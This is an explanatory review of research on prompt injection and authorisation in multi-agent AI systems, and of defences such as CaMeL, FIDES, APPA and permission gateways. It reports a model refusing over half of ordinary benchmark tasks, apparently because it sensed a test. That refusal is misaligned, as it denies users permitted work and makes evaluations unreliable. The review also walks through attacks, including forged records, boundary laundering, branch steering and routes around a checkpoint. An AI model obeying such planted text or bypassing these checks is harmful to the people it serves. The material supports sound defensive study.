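*Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks*, from November 2026, compared LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw in twelve experiments. All four used GPT-4o-mini.

Two experiments tested the same kind of attack with and without an authorisation check. In one, a document contained a request to read a protected file, and an upstream agent passed the request to an agent with file access. In the other, an outsider falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved an action. Without a check, both attacks worked in all four frameworks. Both failed in all four when the software verified that the upstream agent had the right to delegate the request, or required a structured approval record instead of a written claim.

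The timing of a check also mattered. The researchers changed where a file link pointed after the software had approved the link, and in all four frameworks the agent then opened a private file. In another test, LangChain's agent accepted hostile commands, but a required approval step kept them from running.

Some results depended on what the researchers counted. One form of prompt injection got three of the frameworks to open a forbidden file, but none of them revealed its contents in the final answer, so checking only the answer would have missed the file access.

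The paper's tables give one outcome per framework for these authorisation tests, not a success rate. The researchers also built many of the checks themselves, so the results apply to those configurations and not to the frameworks as sold or downloaded.

The researchers did report rates for the memory experiments, each averaged over three rounds. When they put false claims into the current conversation, some as recaps and handover notes, the agents repeated them in 67% of answers on OpenClaw and 93% on AutoGen, with the other two systems in between. In a control without the false claims, the agents never produced them. OpenClaw's lower rate may not reflect better security, because it also gave the fewest correct answers when the conversation contained no false claims.

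False records in long-term memory affected 45% to 49% of answers. This result is harder to interpret because the systems answered only 24% to 33% of questions correctly even on the clean version of the test.

### Finding the component that failed

Operators cannot tell from an overall success rate which part of a system to fix, so Naik and colleagues tested combinations of their strongest and weakest models. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini running the other agents, data leaked once in 6 to 16 queries. With the roles reversed, it leaked at most once in 84 queries, and in most settings not at all. In the first setup, the weaker database agent had reworded the hostile instruction so that the orchestrator no longer detected anything suspicious.

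In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) ran a similar test on Claude Code and Codex with newer models. The orchestrators, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 180 questions about invented facts from a store of files that included forged records. Most of the forgeries supplied a false result but gave no instructions, and they contained signs that a careful reader could notice, such as a date earlier than that of the record they claimed to correct. The weaker sub-agents were Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The table gives the number of wrong answers out of 180.

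| Who read the files | Claude Code, one forged note | Claude Code, five forged records | Codex, one forged note |
|---|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The weaker model, working alone | 22 | 136 | 58 |
| A weaker sub-agent, for the orchestrator | 20 | 75 | 44 |
| An equally strong sub-agent | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Delegation alone was not harmful, since an equally strong sub-agent caused almost no errors. With the five forged records, the weaker sub-agent's summary mentioned the suspicious signs in only 96 of 180 cases. The orchestrator gave the wrong answer in 22% of those cases and in 64% of the cases where the summary omitted the signs. Both the sub-agent and the orchestrator therefore contributed to the errors, although with the single forged note the summary's contents made no clear difference.

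With another type of forgery, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the strong models, gave the wrong answer in 172 of 180 cases when it read the files itself. The researchers made the orchestrators delegate, so the figures don't show how often these products would delegate on their own.

In a smaller test, a weaker sub-agent led to 15 wrong answers out of 40. The number fell to three when the sub-agent had to quote the original record, and to one with a warning that the files might be unreliable. There were no wrong answers when the orchestrator read the record itself.

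### Controls and numbers of trials

A control test with harmless content shows whether the attack caused a failure or the system was already unreliable. When Triedman and colleagues asked their systems to read ordinary files and pages, the systems succeeded 86% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. Wang and Mannby repeated the delegation without forged records and got no wrong answers in 180 questions on either product.

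A result of zero successful attacks means little without the number of trials. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) reran the OMNI-LEAK set-up with an added defence and saw no successful attacks in five trials. An attack that works 45% of the time would still fail in all five trials about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

Repeated runs can also give different results. When Wang and Mannby measured the same fact twice, the two outcomes disagreed in 13% of 3,652 pairs. A single successful defence in a product demonstration is therefore weak evidence that the defence is reliable.

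The number of different attacks also matters. The 3,000 runs per model in OMNI-LEAK came from ten attacks in two versions, so they are better evidence about those attacks than about others. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a large collection of successful attacks may contain the same one many times. A buyer should ask how many distinct attacks a supplier tried.

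Attackers can keep trying, and their long-run chance of success can't be calculated from the single-attempt rate. VentureBeat reports that prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6, in a system that operates a graphical interface, succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the success rate would have reached 98% within 20 attempts, so some cases must be much harder to attack than others. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed.

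### What newer models change

The 45% to 64% measured in the 2025 tests is not a reasonable estimate for a current system, because those models are now old and newer ones resist plain injected commands much better. Explicit instructions in a file failed everywhere Wang and Mannby tried them. On the multi-agent benchmark MultiAgentDojo, with no added defence, none of 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, compared with 36% against GPT-4.1.

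Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the zero may reflect the attacks in the benchmark, and that an adaptive attack could do better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants, who could adjust their attacks, made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

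In OpenAI's own tests in August 2026, indirect injections succeeded against the three GPT-5.6 models in 2.9% to 3.8% of attempts, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. These rates don't measure the probability that a company will suffer a breach.

Making an orchestrator better at resisting commands in outside content helps less against false information that looks like an ordinary record or report. It also helps less when a cheaper model reads the content and the orchestrator sees only its summary. An operator who switches a sub-agent to a cheaper model should therefore repeat the security tests on the whole system, even if the orchestrator stays the same.

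## Separating instructions from data when agents call one another

Newer models resist planted commands better, but outside text can still mislead a model that reads it while deciding what to do. Another approach is to keep that text away from the model that decides. In *Separating Control and Data Planes for Safe Agentic Browsing*, Pupneja argues that AI agents in web browsers mix up the control and data planes. In one case Pupneja cites, text hidden on a Reddit page got a browser agent to leak two-factor login codes.

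### The planner and the reader

The basic design uses two language models. The planner receives the user's request, chooses the steps and can call tools, but never reads outside content. The reader processes emails, web pages and files, but has no tools. When the reader summarises an email, the software stores the summary under a name and gives the planner only the name. The planner never sees the summary but can use the name to have it shown to the user. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, recounts proposing this design in 2023 as the "Dual LLM pattern".

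An email can no longer give the planner instructions, but it can still affect what the reader returns. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and says Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The planner chooses the right steps, but someone who can edit the notes could make the reader return a different address, and the document would go to a stranger.

### CaMeL's plan, tracked values and policy checks

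CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, keeps the two models and adds a check on the values that pass between steps. As Willison describes it, the system works like this:

1. The planner turns the user's request into a program, written in a restricted version of Python. It does this before any tool runs.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. When a step requires understanding a text, the interpreter calls the reader and requires an answer in a fixed form, such as an email address.
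3. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. A value derived from another inherits its record.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares these records with a security policy. It then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

Willison's example is a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

| Step in the program | Source of the values | Policy check |
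|---|---|---|
| Fetch the latest email | An outsider may have written the email | Always allowed |
| Have the reader find Bob's address in it | The address comes from the email, so it is untrusted too | None, because the reader cannot act |
| Send the reminder to that address | The wording comes from the planner, the address from the email | Allowed if the address is already known and trusted; otherwise the user decides |

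The reader can be a smaller model than the planner and run on the user's own machine, so the planner's provider never sees the emails. But a smaller reader may make more mistakes, as the tests with weaker sub-agents showed. The reader cannot change the plan, but it may put false values into it.

CaMeL gives an agent control-flow integrity, which means that untrusted content cannot add steps to the plan set by trusted instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues define a control-flow plan as a program, fixed in advance, that determines which tools run and in what order, given what each tool returns. An agent has control-flow integrity if it follows such a plan and the plan depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. A tool's result may still determine which of the plan's existing branches the agent takes.

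"Other trusted information" includes tool descriptions, so a supplier who writes a false one can still influence the plan. The user's message also counts as trusted. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that this fails when someone tricks the user into pasting in an outsider's text.

Narisetty and colleagues also collect reported figures showing that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat work, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent, and used about 2.8 times as many input tokens. Strict policies can reduce task completion much further. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching on the policy checks halved CaMeL's success on the banking tasks. Someone also has to write and maintain the policies,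 and users who get too many approval requests may start approving everything.

### Information-flow control in FIDES

CaMeL's records are a form of information-flow control, which attaches labels to data and uses them to restrict where the data may go. An integrity label shows whether an outsider could have influenced the data, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes both CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES as versions of the two-model design.

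Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out FIDES's rules for combining labels. As in Louck's scheme for memory, anything derived from two sources is only as trusted as the less trusted one. Only people who may read both sources may read the result:

readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

Suppose the purchasing team and company A may read A's pump quote, and the team and company B may read B's. Only the team may read a comparison of the two, because {team, A} ∩ {team, B} = {team}. FIDES can apply two policies to these labels. An action with serious consequences may go ahead only if trusted information led to it, and a message may go out only if every recipient is a permitted reader. The second policy would stop the assistant from sending the comparison to either supplier, even if a prompt injection had caused it to try.

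CaMeL's planner writes the whole program at the start, whereas FIDES calls its planner again after each step. If a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the planner's conversation, FIDES stores the data under a name and shows the planner only the name. Otherwise, one untrusted email would make the whole conversation untrusted, and the policy would block most later actions.

Sometimes the planner has to know what the content says. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the assistant to check recent emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. FIDES can limit the reader to a yes-or-no answer, which the planner sees. The reader then puts the meeting details into a fixed form, which goes to the calendar without the planner reading it. The sender of an email can influence the planner by only one bit, which is too little to carry an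 instruction, though the event details may still be wrong.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, without these restricted answers. They counted 152 successful attacks on a basic agent, 21 on FIDES with its policies off and none with them on. The benchmark's own scoring recorded three successes with the policies on, but the researchers discounted such cases after reading them, partly because some attacks had changed only the wording of an answer. A count of zero therefore does not mean that every answer was true.

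The next table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policies | 75 | 70 | 99 | 93 |
| Basic, with policies | 37 | 73 | 38 | 20 |
| FIDES, with policies | 59 | 41 | 53 | 48 |

The paper's headline gain of 8 percentage points compares FIDES with the basic agent under policies. The gain doubled to 16 points with o1, a stronger model. Compared with the unprotected agent, FIDES lost about 34 points on average (from 84% to 50%). Part of this loss is deliberate, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent.

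### Recovering from a blocked action in APPA

Labels can only become more restrictive as a task goes on. If a conversation has readers R and trust level t, and a tool returns data labelled (R′, t′), the new label is

(R ∩ R′, min(t, t′)).

An agent that reads one untrusted page may therefore be unable to finish its task. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system that looks for a permitted way to continue.

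APPA checks each tool call twice. Before the call, it works out the label the conversation would have afterwards and applies the policy to that label. If a tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call, checking the current label would reveal the problem only after the email had been sent. When the tool returns, APPA checks the actual result before the agent receives it.

If APPA blocks a call, it reports what would unblock the call. The agent may need to complete an earlier step, get approval for this exact call or have trusted software remove the sensitive parts. The agent can also start a child branch, a disposable copy of the conversation that reads the untrusted material. The child can return only values in a form fixed beforehand, such as a yes or no, a number within limits or a choice from a list. The software then discards the child, and the main conversation keeps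 its label if the operator has decided to trust values of that form. A hostile page can still make the child choose the wrong value from the list.

Kravchenko and colleagues recorded no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs on two benchmarks, and APPA completed 64% to 91% of tasks, depending on the model and benchmark. These runs repeated only 44 task designs, so they are weaker evidence than 1,320 different tasks would be. On business tasks the team wrote, the agent using GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88%. It completed 35% without the advice on unblocking and 57% without child branches, and still no attacks succeeded.

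The same study compared APPA with two FIDES configurations, which completed at most 46% of the business tasks and let through 26% to 35% of attacks. The researchers configured FIDES themselves and did not include policies for several of the rules the tasks tested, such as exact recipients and the order of steps, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well a carefully configured FIDES would perform.

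### How protected agents form an unprotected system

CaMeL was designed for one agent. In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues asked in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* whether its protection still holds when agents call one another. They studied trees of agents, in which the top agent talks to the user and every other agent has one parent that calls it like a tool. Each child treats its parent's message as a user request.

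Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each protected by CaMeL and running GPT-5.2. The user asked the system to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had planted a request in the database to send the data elsewhere. The planners of the database agent and the orchestrator never received this request, so it did not affect their plans. But the orchestrator put the summary into its message to the notification agent, whose planner treated the whole message as the user's instruction and added a step that emailed the data to an outside address. The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another.

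A harmless version could happen in the office assistant. Suppose a footnote in one pump quote contains a request to print the page, and the orchestrator needs a drafting agent to mention the quote's notes in a reply.

| Step | How the software treats the footnote | Does anyone plan to print? |
|---|---|---|
| The reading agent extracts the quote's notes | As a stored value that its planner cannot see | No |
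| The orchestrator receives the notes | As a stored value that its planner cannot see | No |
| The orchestrator's program pastes the notes into its message to the drafting agent | As part of the message | No |
| The drafting agent's planner reads the message | As part of the user's request | Possibly |

Every agent has followed its own rules. The orchestrator's interpreter may have recorded that the notes came from an outsider, but the message does not include that record.

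### The proof

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that any system with at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted data lacks control-flow integrity as a whole, even if each agent has it individually.

The proof rests on an assumption about what users can ask for, which the paper calls expressivity. It has two parts, and "tool" here includes any child agent that an agent can call:

- For any agent and any of its tools, some instruction makes the agent call the tool and return the result.
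- For any two of its tools, some instruction makes the agent call the first and then give the second an input that depends on the first one's result. The two may be the same tool called twice.

Suppose agent A has a tool T whose results are untrusted. The tree has more than one agent, so A has a child or a parent.

1. Suppose A has a child, B. By the second part of the assumption, a user can get A to call T and then send B an instruction that depends on the result. B's plan then depends on untrusted data.
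2. Suppose instead that A has a parent, P. By the first part, some instruction makes A call T and return the result to P. By the second part, a user can get P to send A that instruction and then call A again with a new instruction that depends on what came back. A's second plan then depends on untrusted data.

In both cases untrusted data has helped to determine the system's plan, which control-flow integrity forbids.

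The assumption is realistic for general-purpose assistants, since people usually connect agents so that one agent's findings can direct another. It would not hold in a system whose software sends every agent a fixed instruction. The proof also shows only that some request exposes the weakness. It does not estimate how often ordinary requests do so or how much control an attacker would gain.

### Separate channels for instructions and values

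The repair, multi-CaMeL, splits each call to a child agent into a message and a set of named values. The child's planner reads the message but not the contents of the values, which its program can fetch by name while it runs. In the office example, the message would ask for a reply that uses the attached notes, and the notes would be one of the values. The request to print might appear in the draft, but it could not add a printing step.

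One of the two rules the interpreter enforces is that no message to a child agent may depend on the output of any tool, so each child plans only from trusted text. Replacing every call to a child with that child's plan, all the way down the tree, gives one large plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, so the system has control-flow integrity.

The second rule is that each value keeps its provenance and its list of permitted readers when it passes between agents. Security policies depend on this rule, although control-flow integrity does not. Without it, an email agent could not tell that a value came from a private database two agents earlier.

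The first rule works only if the interpreter tracks values correctly. Garby and colleagues found a gap in CaMeL's tracking. The interpreter labels a variable only when it runs a line that changes the variable. If secret or untrusted data causes the program to skip that line, the variable's unchanged value still reveals something about the data, but the variable gets no label. Multi-CaMeL inherits this gap. CaMeL also retries blocked programs, and each retry can leak one more yes-or-no fact. Multi-CaMeL does not retry, so it avoids that leak.

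Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language, LLMbda, to close such gaps. Every value carries a label, and every operation passes the labels on. They proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, that information cannot lose its labels unless the programmer explicitly removes one. The proof does not cover what an observer could learn from whether a program finishes. An agent written in LLMbda resisted 1,294 of 1,296 attacks in AgentDojo's banking tasks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks.

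Multi-CaMeL's guarantee covers only trees of agents. Agents that exchange messages as equals or share a memory store can influence one another in other ways, and Peters-Gill and colleagues leave those systems to future work. The office assistant has persistent memory, so it would need to keep labels on its stored notes too.

### The test on 949 attack cases

To measure the effect, Peters-Gill and colleagues turned AgentDojo into a multi-agent benchmark, MultiAgentDojo. They divided the tools in each of its four environments among two to four agents and added an orchestrator. Pairing every user task with every attack goal in the same environment gives 40 × 14 + 16 × 9 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 = 949 cases. They tested five models on all 949 cases under three levels of protection. The table shows the attack success rates.

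| Model | No protection | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Protecting each agent separately removed nearly all the successful attacks. Attacks still succeeded in 0.2% of the 4,745 runs, or about nine, and boundary laundering caused every one. Nine cases are too few to show how much the repair matters in practice. The attacks came from a benchmark for single agents and were not designed to cross from one agent to another. An adaptive attacker would target that boundary, so the proof and the Slack example are better evidence for the repair. The agents ran without security policies, so the test measured only control-flow integrity.

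### GPT-5.5's zero without protection

Peters-Gill and colleagues do not take the zero attack success rate against GPT-5.5 as a sign of general robustness, because adaptive attacks might do better. They cite the public competition in which attackers could adjust their methods. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, count 8,648 successful attacks in that competition, including some against every model. Even for the kind of attack tested on GPT-5.5, zero successes in 949 cases is consistent with a true success rate as high as 0.4%.

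AgentDojo may also have become too easy to separate good defences from bad ones. Kravchenko and colleagues left it out of their evaluation because leading models already resist its attack templates without any defence. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks in MultiAgentDojo even though they contained no attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect the model associated the setting with prompt injection tests. If a model reacts to signs of a test, its test results may not predict how it behaves in a real office.

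### The cost in completed tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured usefulness on MultiAgentDojo and on AssetOpsBench, in which an orchestrator and four other agents handle industrial maintenance questions. They excluded 29 AssetOpsBench tasks that lacked the necessary data, leaving 112. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed with no protection, with CaMeL on each agent, and with multi-CaMeL.

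| Model | AssetOpsBench | MultiAgentDojo, no attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4 → 67.0 → 67.9 | 91.1 → 84.4 → 84.4 (excluding refusals) |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5 → 82.1 → 79.5 | 86.6 → 73.2 → 66.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2 → 64.3 → 48.2 | 78.4 → 38.1 → 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9 → 55.4 → 50.9 | 76.3 → 42.3 → 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3 → 20.5 → 26.8 | 27.8 → 13.4 → 7.2 |

On AssetOpsBench, individual protection lowered scores by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered scores by a further 3.2 points on average, and by a further 0.85 for those two models.

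The repair's effect was small on average but varied widely. GPT-4.1 lost another 16 points, a gap that would arise by chance less than 2% of the time if the two results were independent samples. Two models did slightly better with the repair than with individual protection, which is probably noise. On MultiAgentDojo, GPT-5.5 lost about 7 points more with the repair than with individual protection, for a total loss of nearly 21. No attack on that benchmark succeeded against the unprotected GPT-5.5, so an operator would be accepting this loss entirely for protection against attacks that the benchmark does not contain.

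Most failures happened because the planner had to commit to a program before it saw any data. An ordinary agent can add a step after an unexpected result, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the branches it planned. In some AssetOpsBench runs, a child agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby ones, and the parent's program did not detect the mismatch and continued. The planner also needs the exact format of each tool's output in advance. The researchers had to add this to every tool description, which an operator would do once for each tool.

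### Planned branches and false values

Under control-flow integrity, untrusted data can still determine which planned branch runs. Suppose the office assistant's plan puts a supplier on the shortlist if its quote promises delivery within ten days. A supplier who can't deliver that fast can get on the list by promising it anyway, without changing the plan or causing any unauthorized step.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call the deliberate version branch steering. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Plans for these agents average about 40 branches, compared with 4 in AgentDojo, because the planner must prepare for pop-ups, missing buttons and other surprises it can't see. An attacker who controls part of a page can make the reader report something false about the screen, and the program then takes a branch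 the attacker prefers.

Separating the planner from the reader did little to stop branch steering attacks in tests by Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), reported in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*. Their 74 purpose-built attacks succeeded 90.5% of the time against an ordinary agent and 87.8% against the CaMeL version, which had no policies to restrict values.

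Zingrillo and colleagues then had the planner set limits for each branch before the agent saw any outside content. The limits specified which sites the branch could contact and, where the software had a description of the site's functions, which functions and values it could use. With these limits, none of the 199 attacks in their full benchmark succeeded. The limits have to be specific, because in another test where they named only the permitted site, all 14 attacks that misused a different function of that site succeeded. The planner can also make mistakes. In a check of 30 cases, its limits were too strict in one and too loose in another.

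Even precise limits can't ensure that a permitted value is true. If a checkout request contains only item numbers, the software can't check the price the reader saw on screen. Costa and colleagues note that an email could make the reader return an empty summary. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers explicitly excluded attacks that only change text. In the office assistant, a misleading comparison of pumps could reach the purchasing manager without breaking any rule.

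### The comparison with telephone signalling

Multi-CaMeL separates instructions from data much as telephone companies did when they moved commands to a channel callers could not reach. Text from a web page or database cannot enter the message channel, even if it looks like an instruction. Narisetty and colleagues briefly draw the same analogy for defences that work outside the model.

A useful assistant must still let content affect what it does, as Schneier points out. If the plan is to find the cheapest quote, whoever writes the quotes keeps some influence over what happens next.

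The two designs also share a weakness. The separate telephone channel had no good way to check commands from people with access to it. In multi-CaMeL, those people are the user and the suppliers whose tool and agent descriptions the planner reads, and the interpreter does not check whether those descriptions are true.

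## Enforcing limits outside the agents and judging whether they hold

An operator who buys agents from several vendors usually can't rebuild them around an interpreter like CaMeL's, but can put separate software between each agent and everything it acts on to enforce the limits. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general design for this.

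### A checkpoint beside each agent

In this design, each agent has a sidecar, a separate program that intercepts its tool calls, memory operations, messages to other agents and requests to outside services. The sidecar allows an action, redacts part of it, denies it or escalates it to a person. Its rules come from a control plane inside the company's trusted systems, where the agents cannot reach it, so a prompt injection may change what an agent attempts but not the rules.

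A classifier in the sidecar sends some requests to a rule engine, which checks whether the agent may use a particular tool or contact a particular address. It sends others to a semantic checker, which evaluates them based on how sensitive the data is, what the user asked for and what the agent has done recently.

Tran and colleagues argue that neither fixed rules nor a model's judgment is enough alone. A fixed rule can stop an agent from contacting an unapproved company, but not from sharing too much with an approved one. For example, a health app may need a user's medical details, while a restaurant-booking service does not. A model can judge which details each service needs, but if that model is the agent itself, an attack that misleads the agent also removes the protection.

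Network designers often prefer to leave such functions to the machines at the ends of a connection. Tran and colleagues argue that this makes sense only when those machines can perform the functions completely, and a misled agent can't reliably block its own leaks.

### What the design takes from company networks

The central rulebook comes from research on company networks. *SANE* (Casado, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2006) describes a network in which a computer can at first reach only a central controller. To use a server, the computer asks the controller for a capability, which works like the tokens Hardy proposed for files. The capability is an encrypted route to that one server, and every switch on the way checks it. It expires after a few minutes, and the controller can revoke it sooner. This design applies least privilege, the principle that a user or program should have only the access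 its work requires.

SANE required a company to replace its whole network, and the researchers ran it on seven computers for a month. *Ethane* (Casado, Freedman and colleagues, 2007) describes SANE's successor, which kept the central controller but let companies add the new switches gradually. The successor managed about 300 computers at Stanford for four months under a 132-line policy.

SIFF and TVA, two designs against floods of unwanted traffic, require a sender to get the recipient's permission before sending privileged traffic. The Off by Default proposal blocks all communication unless a policy explicitly allows it. Tran and colleagues combine these ideas. An agent starts with no right to send data anywhere and receives narrow, revocable capabilities for each task, which specify the destination, the type of data and the purpose.

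Purpose is the hardest of these to enforce. Ethane identified a user's activity by port number, so two users could disguise their traffic by agreeing on an unusual port. It also could not stop a permitted computer from relaying messages, so if A was allowed to talk to B and B to C, A could reach C through B. Such relaying is normal in a multi-agent system, because an orchestrator's job includes passing one agent's results to another.

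### Whether rules need a model's judgement

Tran and colleagues present a reference design but no test results. The closest evidence comes from *OpenAgentFlow*, in which Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built and tested a system that passes all agents' actions through one shared checkpoint. The checkpoint applies fixed rules first, then looks for sensitive values, and uses a model only for actions that remain unclear or that a rule marks for review.

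The shared checkpoint partly solves Ethane's problem with relayed messages. Suppose an accounting agent reads payroll data, a finance agent puts some of it in a budget report, and a sales agent sends the report to a customer. Each step looks ordinary on its own. OpenAgentFlow keeps track of sensitive values that have passed through it, so it can detect when a different agent tries to send one. It does this by matching text, and some disguised values got past it in the tests.

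The next table compares the full system with rules alone, using the researchers' own 300 cases, and with a model that judges every action, using 1,220 cases from an outside benchmark, AgentDojo-Traj.

| Test | Method | Unsafe actions stopped | Safe actions wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own cases | Rules and value matching only | 94.2% | 7.8% |
| Own cases | Full system | 95.4% | 7.8% |
| AgentDojo-Traj | Model judges every action | 98.6% | 11.4% |
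| AgentDojo-Traj | Full system, with the same model | 96.6% | 2.0% |

Rules did almost as well as the full system on the researchers' own cases, but the researchers had written policies that covered those cases. On the outside benchmark, rules did not settle 41% of the actions, including 346 of the 352 unsafe ones, so the system sent them to the model for a final decision. This supports Tran and colleagues' claim that rules are too coarse, although the study gives no score for rules alone on that benchmark.

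Putting rules in front of the model reduced false alarms from 99 to 17 among 868 safe actions, but increased the number of unsafe actions let through from 5 to 12. An operator whose agents mostly draft documents would probably accept that tradeoff, but one whose agents make payments might not.

In trials on a live Android system, the checkpoint blocked 82.5% of attacks, a lower rate than in the prepared cases. All these tests used fixed cases, so they don't show how the checkpoint would perform against someone who knew its rules and kept trying.

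### How a checkpoint can fail

An attacker may also be able to mislead the semantic checker. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the checker depends partly on context from the agent, which a misled agent could falsify. OpenAgentFlow's fixed checks avoid some of this risk by ignoring agents' claims about where a value came from and using only what the checkpoint observed.

In Tran and colleagues' design, each agent also declares its role and trust level when it starts, and the control plane uses these to determine the agent's capabilities. Unless the control plane checks the declaration against the operator's own list, a false declaration could give an agent extra access, much as a false description can get it assigned tasks.

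The control plane is also a valuable target, because anyone who takes it over can rewrite the rules for every agent. Casado and colleagues warned that an attacker who compromised any one of SANE's controllers would control the whole network. Adding controllers makes the network more reliable but gives attackers more targets. They suggested splitting the controller's key among several servers, so that two must cooperate to issue a capability, but their prototype did not include this. An operator of AI agents could get similar protection by requiring two administrators to approve each rule change.

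Even perfect rules fail if an agent can go around the checkpoint that enforces them. Complete mediation means that every action with a protected effect has to pass through that checkpoint. *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) lists the routes an operator has to find and close, including direct connections to a service, remote sessions, sub-agents, administrators' tools and inherited credentials. The most useful precaution is to give the passwords and keys only to the checkpoint.

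Tran and colleagues leave two gaps. Their rules work best when the operator knows all the agents in advance, but some agents create sub-agents while running. The sidecar checks only what an agent sends, so a malicious document can still reach the agent and mislead it.

### One order under an expiring permission

KedgeFlow shows how narrow a permission can be. An agent that wants to change something goes through these steps:

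1. The agent proposes an action with all its details.
2. Trusted software checks the proposal against the firm's policy and any evidence the policy requires, such as a person's approval. It then signs a permission that specifies the exact action, the program that may use it and when it expires.
3. The agent sends the request and the permission to a gateway. If they match, the gateway marks the permission as used.
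4. The gateway obtains the credentials for the target system, confirms that the policy still allows the action, and sends the request.

In He and Yu's tests, programs made 6,560 attempts to use 82 permissions, with up to 128 programs competing at once, and each permission worked exactly once. The gateway also refused altered requests. The tests ran on one computer with a simulated target, a script in place of a misled model, and test stand-ins for the approval step.

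Suppose the office assistant described earlier can place orders through such a gateway. At 15:00 the purchasing manager approves an order for one pump from company B at €4,100, and the permission expires at 15:15. An attacker has written a price quote that misleads the orchestrator into attempting whatever the attacker wants.

| What the orchestrator attempts | Does it work? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
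| Change the supplier, quantity or price | No | The request no longer matches the permission |
| Place the order twice | No | The first attempt uses up the permission |
| Place the order at 15:20 | No | The permission has expired |
| Let another agent use the permission | No | The permission specifies which program may use it |
| Pay an invoice with the same permission | No | The permission covers only this order |
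| Place the approved order after giving the manager a false comparison | Yes | The gateway does not know which pump is best |
| Hold the order back until 15:15 | Yes | A permission does not force anyone to use it |
| Say that the order failed and ask for a new permission | Yes, if the manager agrees | The gateway treats the second order as a separate action |
| Order through the supplier's website | Yes, if the orchestrator has a password | The request never reaches the gateway |

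The permission limits the damage without anyone having to recognise the attack, as a spending cap does for a model router. The remaining risks mostly involve what the manager believes. For example, to avoid a duplicate order, the manager should check the gateway's record rather than rely on the orchestrator's report. If the supplier's confirmation is lost, the gateway records the result as unknown and keeps the permission marked as used, so the orchestrator can't use it to try again.

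He and Yu also gave the gateway a deliberately permissive policy, and it carried out a harmful action. Permissions that are sensible individually can also cause harm in combination. In one of their examples, a service has three servers and needs two of them running. Two agents each get permission to take a different server out of service. Either action alone would be safe, but together they leave only one server running. KedgeFlow does not yet coordinate separate permissions.

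### Testing with attackers who know the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers reported success rates near zero for most of them. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) reported that leading models are still vulnerable to adaptive prompt injection.

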